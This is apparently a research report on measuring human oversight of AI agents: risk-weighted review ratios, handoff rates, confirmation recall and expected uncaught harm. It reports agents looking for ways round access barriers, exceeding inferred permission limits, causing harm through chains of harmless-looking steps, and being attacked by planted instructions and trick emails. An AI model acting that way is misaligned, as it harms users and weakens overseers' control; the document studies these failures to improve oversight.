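Reversibility is easy to misjudge. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tools into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further action can put things right at a known, limited cost), hard to recover, and irreversible. An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user or agent is authorized to restore it, and nobody outside has seen the change. Posting a public message is therefore not restorable just because the message can be deleted.

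The same action can be reversible in one situation and not in another. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they removed the agent's edit but also erased any work a colleague had added since. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An agent's software can sometimes lower an action's weight by saving a copy and confirming that it exists before the action runs.

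The scale of an action and its effects on others depend on the target as well as the command. *SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026) points out that resetting a database is routine in development and can be catastrophic in production. In one of its test tasks, the user asks about one project's stored files, and the agent has a tool for reclaiming space. The tool has a harmless-sounding name but deletes the stored files of every project on the machine.

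Two identical commands can differ in whether the user authorised them. Anthropic describes an agent that was told to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a code project) and tried to delete the copies on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic's log of internal incidents also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and one that attempted changes to a production database. OpenAI's automated reviewer assesses risk and authorisation separately, and can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

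*CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent should act, check or ask, offers a simple way to combine these properties:

expected harm = *p* × *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, given everything that has happened so far, and *c* is the size of the consequence if it is wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1. Authorisation mostly affects *p*, and the other four properties mostly affect *c*. Suppose a payment has a *c* of 0.8. If the user named the payee and the amount, *p* might be 1% and the expected harm 0.008. If the agent guessed the payee, *p* might be 20% and the expected harm 0.16, or 20 times as much. Few organisations can estimate *p* for each action, so weights often reflect *c* alone. The log should then record authorisation in a separate column.

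### Risk and human involvement on Anthropic's API

The sample of about a million API tool calls from Anthropic is the broadest evidence on how consequential agents' actions are. The model that labelled the calls produced these shares:

| What the model judged | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The action appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
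| A person appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| A person appeared to be involved, on the simplest tasks | 87% |
| A person appeared to be involved, on highly complex tasks | 67% |

The simplest tasks include editing a line of code, and the complex ones include writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. But complexity doesn't measure consequence, since changing one line on a live payment system is simple and could do a lot of damage.

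The figures for human involvement are upper bounds, not counting any human checks outside the API, because the model sometimes marked a person as involved when there was none. "Involved in some way" is also a looser standard than approving the action in question.

Even a small labelling error matters for rare categories. If only 0.3% of calls were truly irreversible and the model wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, the measured share would be about 0.8%, and most of the flagged calls would be false alarms.

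The averages also don't show whether a person was involved in the irreversible actions, which is the question that matters most for oversight. About 8,000 calls in the sample appeared irreversible, and about 270,000 appeared to have no person involved, but a person could have been involved in all of the irreversible calls or in none of them. Calculating a weighted ratio requires knowing, for each action, both how consequential it was and whether a person was involved.

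Anthropic's model also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that nothing bad follows if the action goes wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means that the agent appears to follow explicit instructions, and high autonomy that it operates independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. These groups are among the highest on one scale or the other:

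| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

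Retrieving medical records only reads data, yet it scored higher than changing a live application. A scheme that gave every read the lowest weight would therefore give too little weight to some sensitive actions. The highest-scoring group may consist of safety tests rather than real misuse.

These scores make poor weights as they stand. Anthropic treats them as a way to compare actions, so a score of 6 doesn't mean three times the harm of a score of 2. Averaging also hides rare high-risk calls. If 99 calls have a risk of 1 and one has a risk of 10, the average is 1.09.

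Stein graded agents' tools differently, by the occupation each tool supports. The grades come from a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Most tools that change something supported medium-stakes occupations, but finance had unusually many high-stakes ones. The number of public tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But an occupation is only a rough guide to the stakes of a single action. The medical tools in the sample, for example, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions. General-purpose tools are even harder to grade, because a click in a browser can open a news page or confirm a bank transfer.

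### Calculating a weighted ratio

With a weight for every action, the calculation is short:

weighted oversight ratio = summed weight of reviewed actions ÷ summed weight of all actions

Suppose the hypothetical team sorts its 10,000 actions into three classes. Light actions include reading files and editing code inside the project. Medium actions include changes to a shared test server. Severe actions include emails to customers and changes to the production database.

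| Class | Weight | Actions | Total weight | Actions reviewed | Weight reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 9,400 | 9,400 | 700 | 700 |
| Medium | 10 | 520 | 5,200 | 260 | 2,600 |
| Severe | 100 | 80 | 8,000 | 40 | 4,000 |
| All | | 10,000 | 22,600 | 1,000 | 7,300 |

The weighted ratio is 7,300 ÷ 22,600, or 32%. If people had used all 1,000 reviews on light actions, the weighted ratio would have been 1,000 ÷ 22,600, or 4.4%. The unweighted ratio is 10% in both cases.

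With the same number of reviews, the team could have reached a maximum of 60% by checking all 80 severe actions, all 520 medium ones and 400 light ones. Comparing the actual ratio with this maximum shows how much of the shortfall comes from doing too few reviews and how much from reviewing the wrong actions.

If the weights are proportional to expected harm, the ratio is the share of expected harm in the actions people reviewed. The share that reviewers prevent is smaller. If the team's reviewers refused 13.6% of the dangerous actions they saw, as Anthropic's testers did, they would prevent only about 4% of the expected harm.

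### The weights are judgments

Scales such as "light, medium, severe" rank actions but don't show how much more severe one level is than another. The team chose weights of 1, 10 and 100, but other numbers would be as easy to defend. In the table below, the team reviews 1,000 actions in each of three weeks but divides them differently among the classes. Week B is the week used in the calculation above.

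| Week | Light, medium and severe actions reviewed | Ratio with weights 1, 3, 10 | Ratio with weights 1, 10, 100 | Ratio with weights 1, 100, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500, 480, 20 | 18% | 32% | 29% |
| B | 700, 260, 40 | 16% | 32% | 50% |
| C | 900, 40, 60 | 14% | 32% | 70% |

Week A has the best oversight with the first set of weights and the worst with the third. With the team's own weights, all three weeks have equal oversight. A team that chose its weights after seeing the results could support whichever conclusion it preferred.

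Even the order of the classes involves a choice. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, proposes a seven-level scale:

1. No harmful effect
2. A harmful attempt that a control blocked
3. A reversible change that affects only the user
4. An irreversible change that affects only the user
5. An effect on another person or on something shared
6. An expansion of access, such as sharing a file with an outsider
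7. A chain of harmful actions that grow more severe

On this scale, a calendar invitation sent to a colleague by mistake ranks above the permanent loss of the user's own files, though a user with no backup might consider the lost files worse.

People and models also disagree about which class an action belongs to, much as raters disagree about which actions are dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools with help from AI. When Sufi reviewed a sample, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were higher than the draft. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could undo it. AI had proposed most of the new ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, so the review was not independent. Two independent reviewers might agree more or less often.

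Labels from the tools' makers are not enough to classify tools by consequence. Makers can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their own classes for 481 tools. The resulting classes differed from their own draft classification for 118 tools. For 61 of those, the difference would have changed whether the software asked a person for approval.

### Harmless steps can add up to harm

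Weighting each action separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Reading a customer list and sending a request to an outside website may each be part of an agent's job, but an agent that reads the list and then sends a request may have leaked the list.

Hu and colleagues tested how often coding agents cause harm through a sequence of steps that each look harmless. They gave 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 716 coding tasks in isolated project environments. They excluded runs in which the agent failed without doing harm or refused work it could have done safely. Such harm occurred in an average of 21% of the remaining runs, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% across models. The share was highest for unauthorised access (33%) and lowest for the destruction of files (8%), where a single command is often enough. Every task contained a hazard by design, so the rates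 in ordinary work should be far lower.

Models that grade logs can overlook such sequences too. Owiredu-Ashley had three models grade recorded attacks, and their grades agreed closely on most. But whenever an agent first sent data out and then did something worse, all three graded the chain by the first harmful step alone. The test contained only a few such chains.

One remedy is to let an action's weight depend on what came before it. Waghmare and Sufi tested such a rule on 2,158 recorded runs. Once an agent has read data, the rule treats any later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks.

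| When the software asks a person | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| By the rule that considers earlier reads | 29 | 1,904 |

The rule paused 11 more harmful actions than the second policy, but it also paused harmless runs nine more times. It paused those 11 actions only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The runs all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no person answered the prompts, so the test shows when the software would have prompted a person but not what that person would have decided.

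Suppose 30 of the invented team's light actions were web requests that followed a read of confidential data, and people reviewed none of them. The rule would move these actions to the severe class, which would lower the weighted ratio from 32% to 29% and the share of severe actions that people reviewed from 50% to 36%.

A single tool call can also contain several steps, so the weight of a script should reflect everything it does. A chain of commands should have at least the weight of its most serious command.

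### Rare severe actions make the figure unstable

The team's 80 severe actions make up 0.8% of its activity but 35% of the total weight. Reviewing one more of them raises the weighted ratio as much as reviewing 100 more light actions. A single extreme action can also change the ratio greatly. If the agent also took one action with a weight of 10,000, such as deleting the production database, the week's weighted ratio would be 53% if a person had reviewed it and 22% if not.

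Small teams have too few severe actions for a weekly coverage figure to be reliable. If a team had four in a week and reviewed two, its coverage would be 50%, but the 95% confidence interval for its underlying review rate would be about 15% to 85%. Pooling several months gives a steadier figure, though the agent and its settings may change in that time.

Severe actions are also easy to miss when counting. In 2026 Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real outside system, and found three. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. Because break-ins were so rare, this one case raised their count by a third.

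### One weighted figure or a table by class

A table of coverage by severity class avoids some of these problems. The three weeks that all had a weighted ratio of 32% look very different in one:

| Class | Reviewed in week A | Reviewed in week B | Reviewed in week C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Medium | 92% | 50% | 8% |
| Severe | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Severe actions nobody reviewed | 60 | 40 | 20 |

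To use the table, the team has to decide which class each action belongs to, but not how many light actions equal a severe one. The team can also look up the actions in the last row and ask why nobody saw them. If most were customer emails, for example, the team could fix the problem by requiring confirmation before each message.

A single weighted figure makes a trend easier to follow, as long as the weights stay fixed and the team publishes them. The team should report it alongside the table, because the figure could rise from 32% to 40% entirely through better coverage of medium-consequence actions while coverage of severe ones fell.

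Neither format shows how closely people reviewed the actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 21% said they often approved, without close review, an agent's requests to read secrets or other sensitive files, and 36% said the same of requests to use the internet or outside services. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. All these approvals would appear in a log as reviewed. A team that relies on its coverage of severe actions should therefore plant test actions in that class and report the catch rate alongside the coverage figure.

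## Handoffs and confirmations in customer-service, browser and computer-use agents

Permission prompts suit coding agents because the software can hold back any command until a person answers. A customer-service agent usually gets human help by passing the whole case to an employee. An agent that operates a web browser asks its user to confirm a few important steps, such as placing an order, and does the rest without asking. Prompt coverage could be close to zero for both kinds of agent, even if the customer-service agent handed a third of its cases to employees or the browser agent's user approved every purchase.

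### Handoff, containment and resolution

| Measure | What it counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff rate | Cases that the agent passed to a person | All cases the agent started |
| Containment rate | Cases that closed without a person | All cases the agent started |
| Resolution rate | Cases that ended with the customer's problem solved | All cases the agent started |

Once every case has closed, the handoff and containment rates add up to 100%. Neither rate determines the resolution rate, because either kind of case can end with the problem unsolved. A company that publishes a resolution rate should say whether it includes problems that employees solved after a handoff.

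A case may be recorded as contained even though the customer gave up. Suppose someone asks a shop's agent about a missing parcel, receives the same tracking link three times and closes the window. After a period of silence, the software closes the case and records it as contained, just as it would for a customer who found the parcel with the first link. The customer who gave up may phone the next day, which opens a new case in another system, or never contact the shop again.

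A company can therefore raise containment by making its employees harder to reach. To find out whether contained cases were solved, it can check whether customers contacted it again about the same problem on any channel, or it can survey them. Checking for repeat contacts misses customers who gave up, and surveys miss those who don't reply. Having employees check a random sample of contained cases against the order records takes more work but avoids both gaps.

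Klarna, a Swedish payments company, moved some customer-service work back to people after giving it to an AI assistant. In February 2024 it announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. It also reported 25% fewer repeat enquiries, which is some evidence that customers were not giving up and trying again. In May 2025, however, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The two-thirds figure is closer to a containment rate than a resolution rate, so it could have stayed high while the quality of the answers fell.

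### Why a handoff rate is not an approval rate

Suppose an online shop's agent starts 10,000 cases in a month and hands 30% of them to employees. The shop later checks how every case ended.

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| An employee took over and solved the problem | 2,700 |
| An employee took over but could not solve it | 300 |
| The agent solved the problem alone | 5,600 |
| The customer gave up without reaching a person | 900 |
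| The agent closed the case with a wrong answer | 500 |

The handoff rate is 30% and the containment rate is 70%, but the agent solved only 56% of all cases alone, so one in five contained cases ended with the problem unsolved.

The 30% handoff rate measures how often people took over whole cases, so it isn't comparable to the 97% approval rate for Claude Code permission prompts, which measures how often users let single actions proceed.

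The shop could have both rates at once. Suppose the agent makes six tool calls per case, or 60,000 in total, and an employee has to approve every refund above $100. If the agent requests 400 such refunds and employees approve 388, the approval rate is 97% and prompt coverage is 0.7% of tool calls, while the handoff rate is still 30%. If the agent also issues 2,000 smaller refunds without asking, all of them could fall in the 7,000 cases that no employee took over.

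Dividing the 3,000 handoffs by the 60,000 actions gives five handoffs per 100 actions, but this rate does not measure prompt coverage either. An employee who takes over a case did not decide whether the agent should take its earlier actions. If the agent cancelled the wrong order before handing over the case, the employee could only repair the damage afterwards.

Customers' own confirmations should also be counted separately. A customer who answers "yes" when the agent offers a refund has an obvious interest in the money, so the confirmation guards against a refund the customer doesn't want but not against one the shop shouldn't give.

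Like an approval rate, the handoff rate depends on the mix of requests. If the shop sends the agent another 5,000 simple questions about opening hours, and 2% of them reach an employee, the overall rate drops from 30% to about 21%. So the shop should report the rate separately for refunds, complaints and simple questions.

### How far deployed agents went in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents for many kinds of work, including finance, health care and corporate services. The survey ran from 28 July to 29 October 2025 and received 306 valid responses. The main results cover the 86 systems that were in production or a pilot.

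Of these systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered this question, and they were not a random sample. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events at Berkeley, an online course and professional networks. Even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 79% for the 68% figure. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

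The 68% is a share of systems, so a pilot with 20 users counts as much as a service with a million. It is based on how many steps an agent runs unattended, and a company cannot convert it into a handoff rate because a person might intervene after every five steps and still leave the agent to finish the case. The result also predates the models of 2026, which can work alone for much longer.

The researchers' 20 interviews with development teams help explain the short runs. Sixteen of the teams used workflows with a predefined sequence of tasks. For example, an agent that prepared insurance approval requests always looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed the medical need, and then identified risks. Teams chose these limits because they wanted predictable behaviour and a point where an expert could check the work.

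In one team, the agent recommended repairs to a computer system and engineers carried them out. A log of the agent's actions would contain no approvals, even though people decided on every change. An organisation that works this way could count how often engineers follow the agent's recommendations, and plant faulty recommendations to see how often engineers notice them.

Some of the teams had a second model assign a confidence score to each answer. They sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The invented shop could use the same method on its 7,000 contained cases. If employees checked 200 at random and found 40 unsolved, the shop could estimate that 20% of contained cases were unsolved, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 26%. It could not make that estimate by checking only the low-confidence cases.

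Just over half of the surveyed systems mainly served a company's own employees, and 40% served outside customers. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they often deployed internally first because mistakes did less harm there and experts were nearby. As agents move from employees to customers, users may know less about the task and be less able to check the agent's work.

### Three ways a browser agent stops for its user

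A computer-use agent receives a screenshot, chooses a click or text to type, and then receives a new screenshot. Anthropic began a test programme for such an agent in 2024, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI released its first, Operator, in January 2025. Google DeepMind lists transactions on a user's behalf among the intended uses of its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model.

Software that supervises a coding agent can often recognise a risky command from its text. Risky clicks are harder to recognise because the same action can open a photograph or submit a payment. Users would not tolerate being asked about every click, so OpenAI trained the model behind Operator to recognise consequential steps and ask about them, and added other stops for sensitive information.

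| Stop | When it happens | What the user does | Best denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Before a step that changes something outside the browser session, such as sending an email | Checks what the agent has prepared and tells it whether to proceed | Steps that needed confirmation |
| Takeover | When a site asks for a password or payment details | Takes control and types them in | Logins and payments |
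| Required watching | On sensitive sites, such as email | Keeps the page open and stays active | Time the agent spends on those sites |

In an example from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a user asks Operator to delete all the emails under one label. Operator selects them, reports that it is about to delete them and asks the user to confirm. The user can stop a mistake at that point, but only if Operator identifies deletion as an action that needs confirmation. In Claude Code's manual mode, by contrast, the software imposes a permission prompt whether or not the model asks for confirmation.

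Letting the user take over to enter a password keeps the agent from having to handle it. Futurism reported that Operator also returned control to the user when it got stuck. A count of takeovers can therefore include both security measures and agent failures, so the log should record the reason for each one. Analysts should also exclude the user's clicks from the agent's total, or a long takeover will look like a burst of agent activity.

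OpenAI calls required watching "watch mode". It pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. In ChatGPT agent, the successor OpenAI released in July 2025, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run once the agent had used its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in bank account. Watch mode guarantees that somebody is at the screen, but not that they are paying attention.

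Operator also refused some tasks, such as banking transactions. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 94% of the tasks in this category that it should have refused. Refusals reduce the number of steps that need a person, but no person takes part in them, so they belong with actions that a rule or automated reviewer blocks.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also operate a computer. According to OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026, requests to use an app on the computer still went straight to the user, even when an automated reviewer handled other approvals. The reviewer could approve access to a new website in the browser. An analyst who treated all of Codex's approvals as automated would therefore miss some human decisions. Because the user approves an app rather than each click, one decision may cover everything the agent then does in that app.

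### How often the agent asks when it should

An agent's tendency to ask is measurable as

confirmation recall = steps at which the agent asked ÷ steps at which it should have asked

OpenAI measured this for Operator on 607 test tasks in 20 categories of risky action and ran a confirmation test on two later agents. In July 2025 it published new figures for both versions of Operator.

| Agent | Release | Recall published at release | Recall published in July 2025 |
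|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o | January 2025 | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator with o3 | May 2025 | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 91.0% |

These figures don't show a clear trend. The two-point gain between the first two agents could be chance, given that the test has about 600 tasks. Both scores were also more than a point lower when OpenAI republished them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the 91.0% is an underestimate because the test wrongly marked many correct runs as failures.

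Recall averaged 91% but was nearly perfect for the steps where a mistake would do the most harm. OpenAI (2025) found that the o3 version of Operator asked before every financial transaction in the test. ChatGPT agent did too, and it also asked before every change to who could see a document and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. A company that weighted steps by the seriousness of their consequences would therefore report a higher figure than one that counted them equally.

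Recall does not penalise unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, but its user would soon start answering without reading. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of questions that were unnecessary. If an agent makes 50 clicks to buy a pair of shoes and asks only before paying, the one step that needs confirmation, its prompt coverage is 2%, its recall is 100%, and it has asked no unnecessary questions.

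Recall also doesn't measure whether the user catches the mistake. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator on 100 tasks like those it expected from users and found 13 harmful errors. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such errors by about 90%.

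That estimate is close to what would follow if users caught every mistake put before them. As with prompt coverage, multiplying recall by the user's catch rate gives the rough share of mistakes stopped:

| User's catch rate | Recall | Mistakes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 92% |
| 60%, as in Yan's experiment when people decided on every action | 92% | 55% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands | 92% | 13% |

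The last two catch rates come from different tasks, so they can't predict how Operator's users behaved. A wrong shoe size in a shopping basket may be much easier to spot than a dangerous command. But the table shows how much of the claimed protection depends on the user, and a test of the model alone doesn't include the user.

All the recall figures come from tests of OpenAI's agents on tasks chosen to need a confirmation, so they don't measure recall in real use. To measure that, a company would have to find the steps where its agent should have asked for confirmation but didn't, and the log doesn't mark those steps. Reviewers could look for them in a random sample of sessions, including sessions with no confirmations.

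### From asking to avoiding harm

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes deliberately difficult tests in realistic email, sales and project-management software, with vague instructions and confusingly similar files. Every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when the model must stop for approval. Users get the policy by default.

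| Result of the test | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the harms tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy reduced unauthorised transactions by about 81% for the older model, Sol, and 37% for Astra. It barely changed how often Astra sent out private data. One likely reason is that a model can request confirmation only for disclosures it detects, and disclosures are harder to detect than purchases.

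These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier recall figures, which measure whether the agent asked for confirmation. The newer test measures whether harm occurred, and an agent can avoid harm either by asking or by choosing the safe route on its own. Astra without the policy caused less harm than Sol with it, so a company that switched from Sol to Astra might see fewer confirmations and fewer accidents, at least on tasks like these. The harm rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use because OpenAI deliberately made the tasks hard.

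An agent should also stop when it meets a barrier, such as a message that denies it access to a file. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces, without its usual outer safeguards. With its reasoning set to maximum, Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, but in each of these attempts the agent should have respected the limit or gone back to the user. In a log, a successful workaround may look like a task that needed no human help.

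### Personal agents at the end of 2026

Personal agents combine browsing with email, calendars and messages, and can start work without a new request. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, published on 29 September 2026, describes Dots as always-on agents that can work on their own. Each Dot has a cloud computer and browser, takes on recurring jobs, and can contact its user by text message, email or Slack. The user may be asleep when a Dot needs an answer, so a log should record how long each question went unanswered and what the Dot did in the meantime.

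OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for Dots and gave it higher priority than the equivalent instructions in Codex. Early testers found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and sought confirmation. OpenAI changed the policy and retested some of the scenarios, including ones in which the user had told the Dot never to ask permission, and the changes fixed the problems in the retested scenarios. A Dot may therefore still ask for confirmation after a user has told it not to, so the user's stated preference is a poor guide to how many questions to expect.

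In one test, OpenAI gave Dots 500 simulated emails per run, 166 of them written to trick the agent into actions such as forwarding mail or diverting a payment. None of these tricks worked in any of the 100 runs. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, Dots commonly withheld the risky action and told or asked the user about it. This is a strong result, but with 100 runs the true failure rate could be as high as about 3% per run.

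In long-running work, permission for one task may not extend to the next. OpenAI gave Dots a series of related tasks whose limits often changed without the user saying so. Dots exceeded the intended limits in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of these violations was severe, and a typical one was carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. In a separate test, Dots respected all 17 explicit changes of permission. They seem to have more trouble inferring a limit than obeying a stated one, so a confirmation should name the task it covers.

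OpenAI also tested an automated reviewer on Dots' actions. It edited real employee sessions to make an action improper, for example by deleting the words with which the user had allowed it. The reviewer did slightly worse when the user's authorisation was ambiguous, which is also when asking the user would be most useful.

Purchases have a firmer check. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) describes a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, starting with Dots for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Every purchase requires a security check. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items, is told the total, chooses a card and approves with a check such as a fingerprint or Face ID.

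Prompt coverage of Wallet purchases is therefore 100% by design. The check is also better evidence of a human decision than a click in an employee's account, because another agent could have made that click. It can't show that the user read the list of items. Purchases by any other route, such as a card already saved on a shop's website, would have to be counted separately.

OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, Steele reports. If Wallet later allows standing permissions, a count of approved purchases could be misleading. Suppose a Dot makes 40 purchases in a month. It makes 36, worth $1,200 in total, under a standing permission for groceries, and asks about the other four, worth $2,800 in total. The user has individually approved only 10% of the purchases but 70% of the spending.

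OpenAI's test results for Dots cover harmful outcomes and resistance to attack, but they do not include a confirmation recall figure like the one for Operator, or a rate of confirmations in real use. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* identifies Meta's Muse as the rival product. For a fair comparison, both companies would need to report how often the agent asked for confirmation, how often it acted without asking when it should have, and how often users refused. The figures would need to cover the same kinds of step, such as payments and messages to strangers.

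## Judging whether a falling oversight ratio means rising risk

When people check a smaller share of an agent's actions, the risk of harm can rise or fall, depending on what replaced their checks, how much more the agent now does, and how soon somebody notices a mistake.

### A formula for uncaught harm

A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

expected uncaught harm = *N* × *p* × *s* × (1 − *k*)

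Here *N* is the number of actions, *p* is the chance that an action is dangerous, *s* is the average severity of the harm if a dangerous action runs, and *k* is the share of dangerous actions that a person, a rule or an automated reviewer stops. The oversight ratio does not appear in the formula. Human attention reduces risk when it raises *k* or lowers *p*, as when a developer rules out a risky approach during planning.

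The invented team's agent takes 10,000 actions in a week, and ten of them are dangerous, so *p* is 0.1%. If every dangerous action has a severity of 1, the expected harm equals the number of dangerous actions that run. With human prompts, eight of the ten reach a person, who refuses 13.6% of them. In the table, the automated reviewer is assumed to see all ten, and it blocks 89% of them. Both rates come from Anthropic's test.

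| What checks the actions | Prompt coverage | Dangerous actions that run, out of 10 | The same after activity trebles, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answer prompts | 10% | 8.9 | 26.7 |
| An automated reviewer decides | About 0% | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Nothing (permission-skipping mode) | 0% | 10 | 30 |

Switching to the automated reviewer and skipping permissions both reduce prompt coverage from 10% to roughly zero. The reviewer cuts the number of executed dangerous actions from about nine to about one, while skipping permissions raises it to ten. A team tracking only prompt coverage could not tell the two changes apart.

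Skipping permissions looks only slightly worse than human prompts in this example because the people catch so few dangerous actions. If they refused 60% of the ones they saw, about five would run in the original week, and skipping permissions would nearly double the harm. The reviewer's result also depends on which actions reach it. If the team's rules still let two of the ten dangerous actions skip review, about three would run instead of one.

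Tripling the activity triples the harm in every row, but 3.3 is still far below the original 8.9. The team's activity would have to grow about eightfold before the reviewer let through as many dangerous actions as people did in the original week. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which is well short of eightfold, although each pull request may now involve more actions. If activity tripled and the team also gave its agent access to more important systems, so that each mistake did three times the damage, the expected harm would be 9.9, slightly more than at the start.

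A ratio can also fall without anyone changing a setting. Suppose the team's activity triples but its people still see only 1,000 prompts, eight of them for dangerous actions. Prompt coverage falls from 10% to 3.3%, and about 29 dangerous actions run. The harm per action barely changes, from 0.089% to 0.096%, but the total harm, which is what the team's customers experience, more than triples.

The formula doesn't account for harms that occur together. When projects share a reviewer, a gap in what that reviewer catches can let the same mistake through in all of them at about the same time. Two teams with the same expected harm may therefore face very different amounts of harm in their worst week.

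### Different risks at the same oversight ratio

The chance that an agent does something dangerous varies widely between models. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents in 72 scenarios containing planted instructions to leak data, commit fraud or steal login details. The company ran each scenario ten times.

| Agent | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |
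| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | Permission-skipping | 0.09% on average |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | Auto mode | 0% |

No row relies on a person approving each action, yet the attack success rate ranges from zero to almost one in five. The automated reviewer reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 69%. The Claude models had almost no successful attacks to begin with. If the 0.09% is an average over three models with 720 attempts each, it represents about two successes, too few to show whether auto mode added any protection.

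Anthropic paid for this test and makes the agents that did best. The test also used a browser connection without the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI normally supply, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The near-zero rate for Claude doesn't make it safe to skip permissions, because even without an attack by outsiders, an agent can do harm by misunderstanding its own user.

### Harm in flagged sessions

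The most direct comparison of real sessions covers that kind of harm. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, limited to accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant a reversible change in the local workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

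Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested. Since people make far more decisions per action under manual approval, this is evidence against the idea that fewer human decisions per action always means more harm.

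It is weaker evidence that auto mode is safer overall, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. The rate among all sessions also depends on how many the pipeline flags:

flagged harm per session = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm

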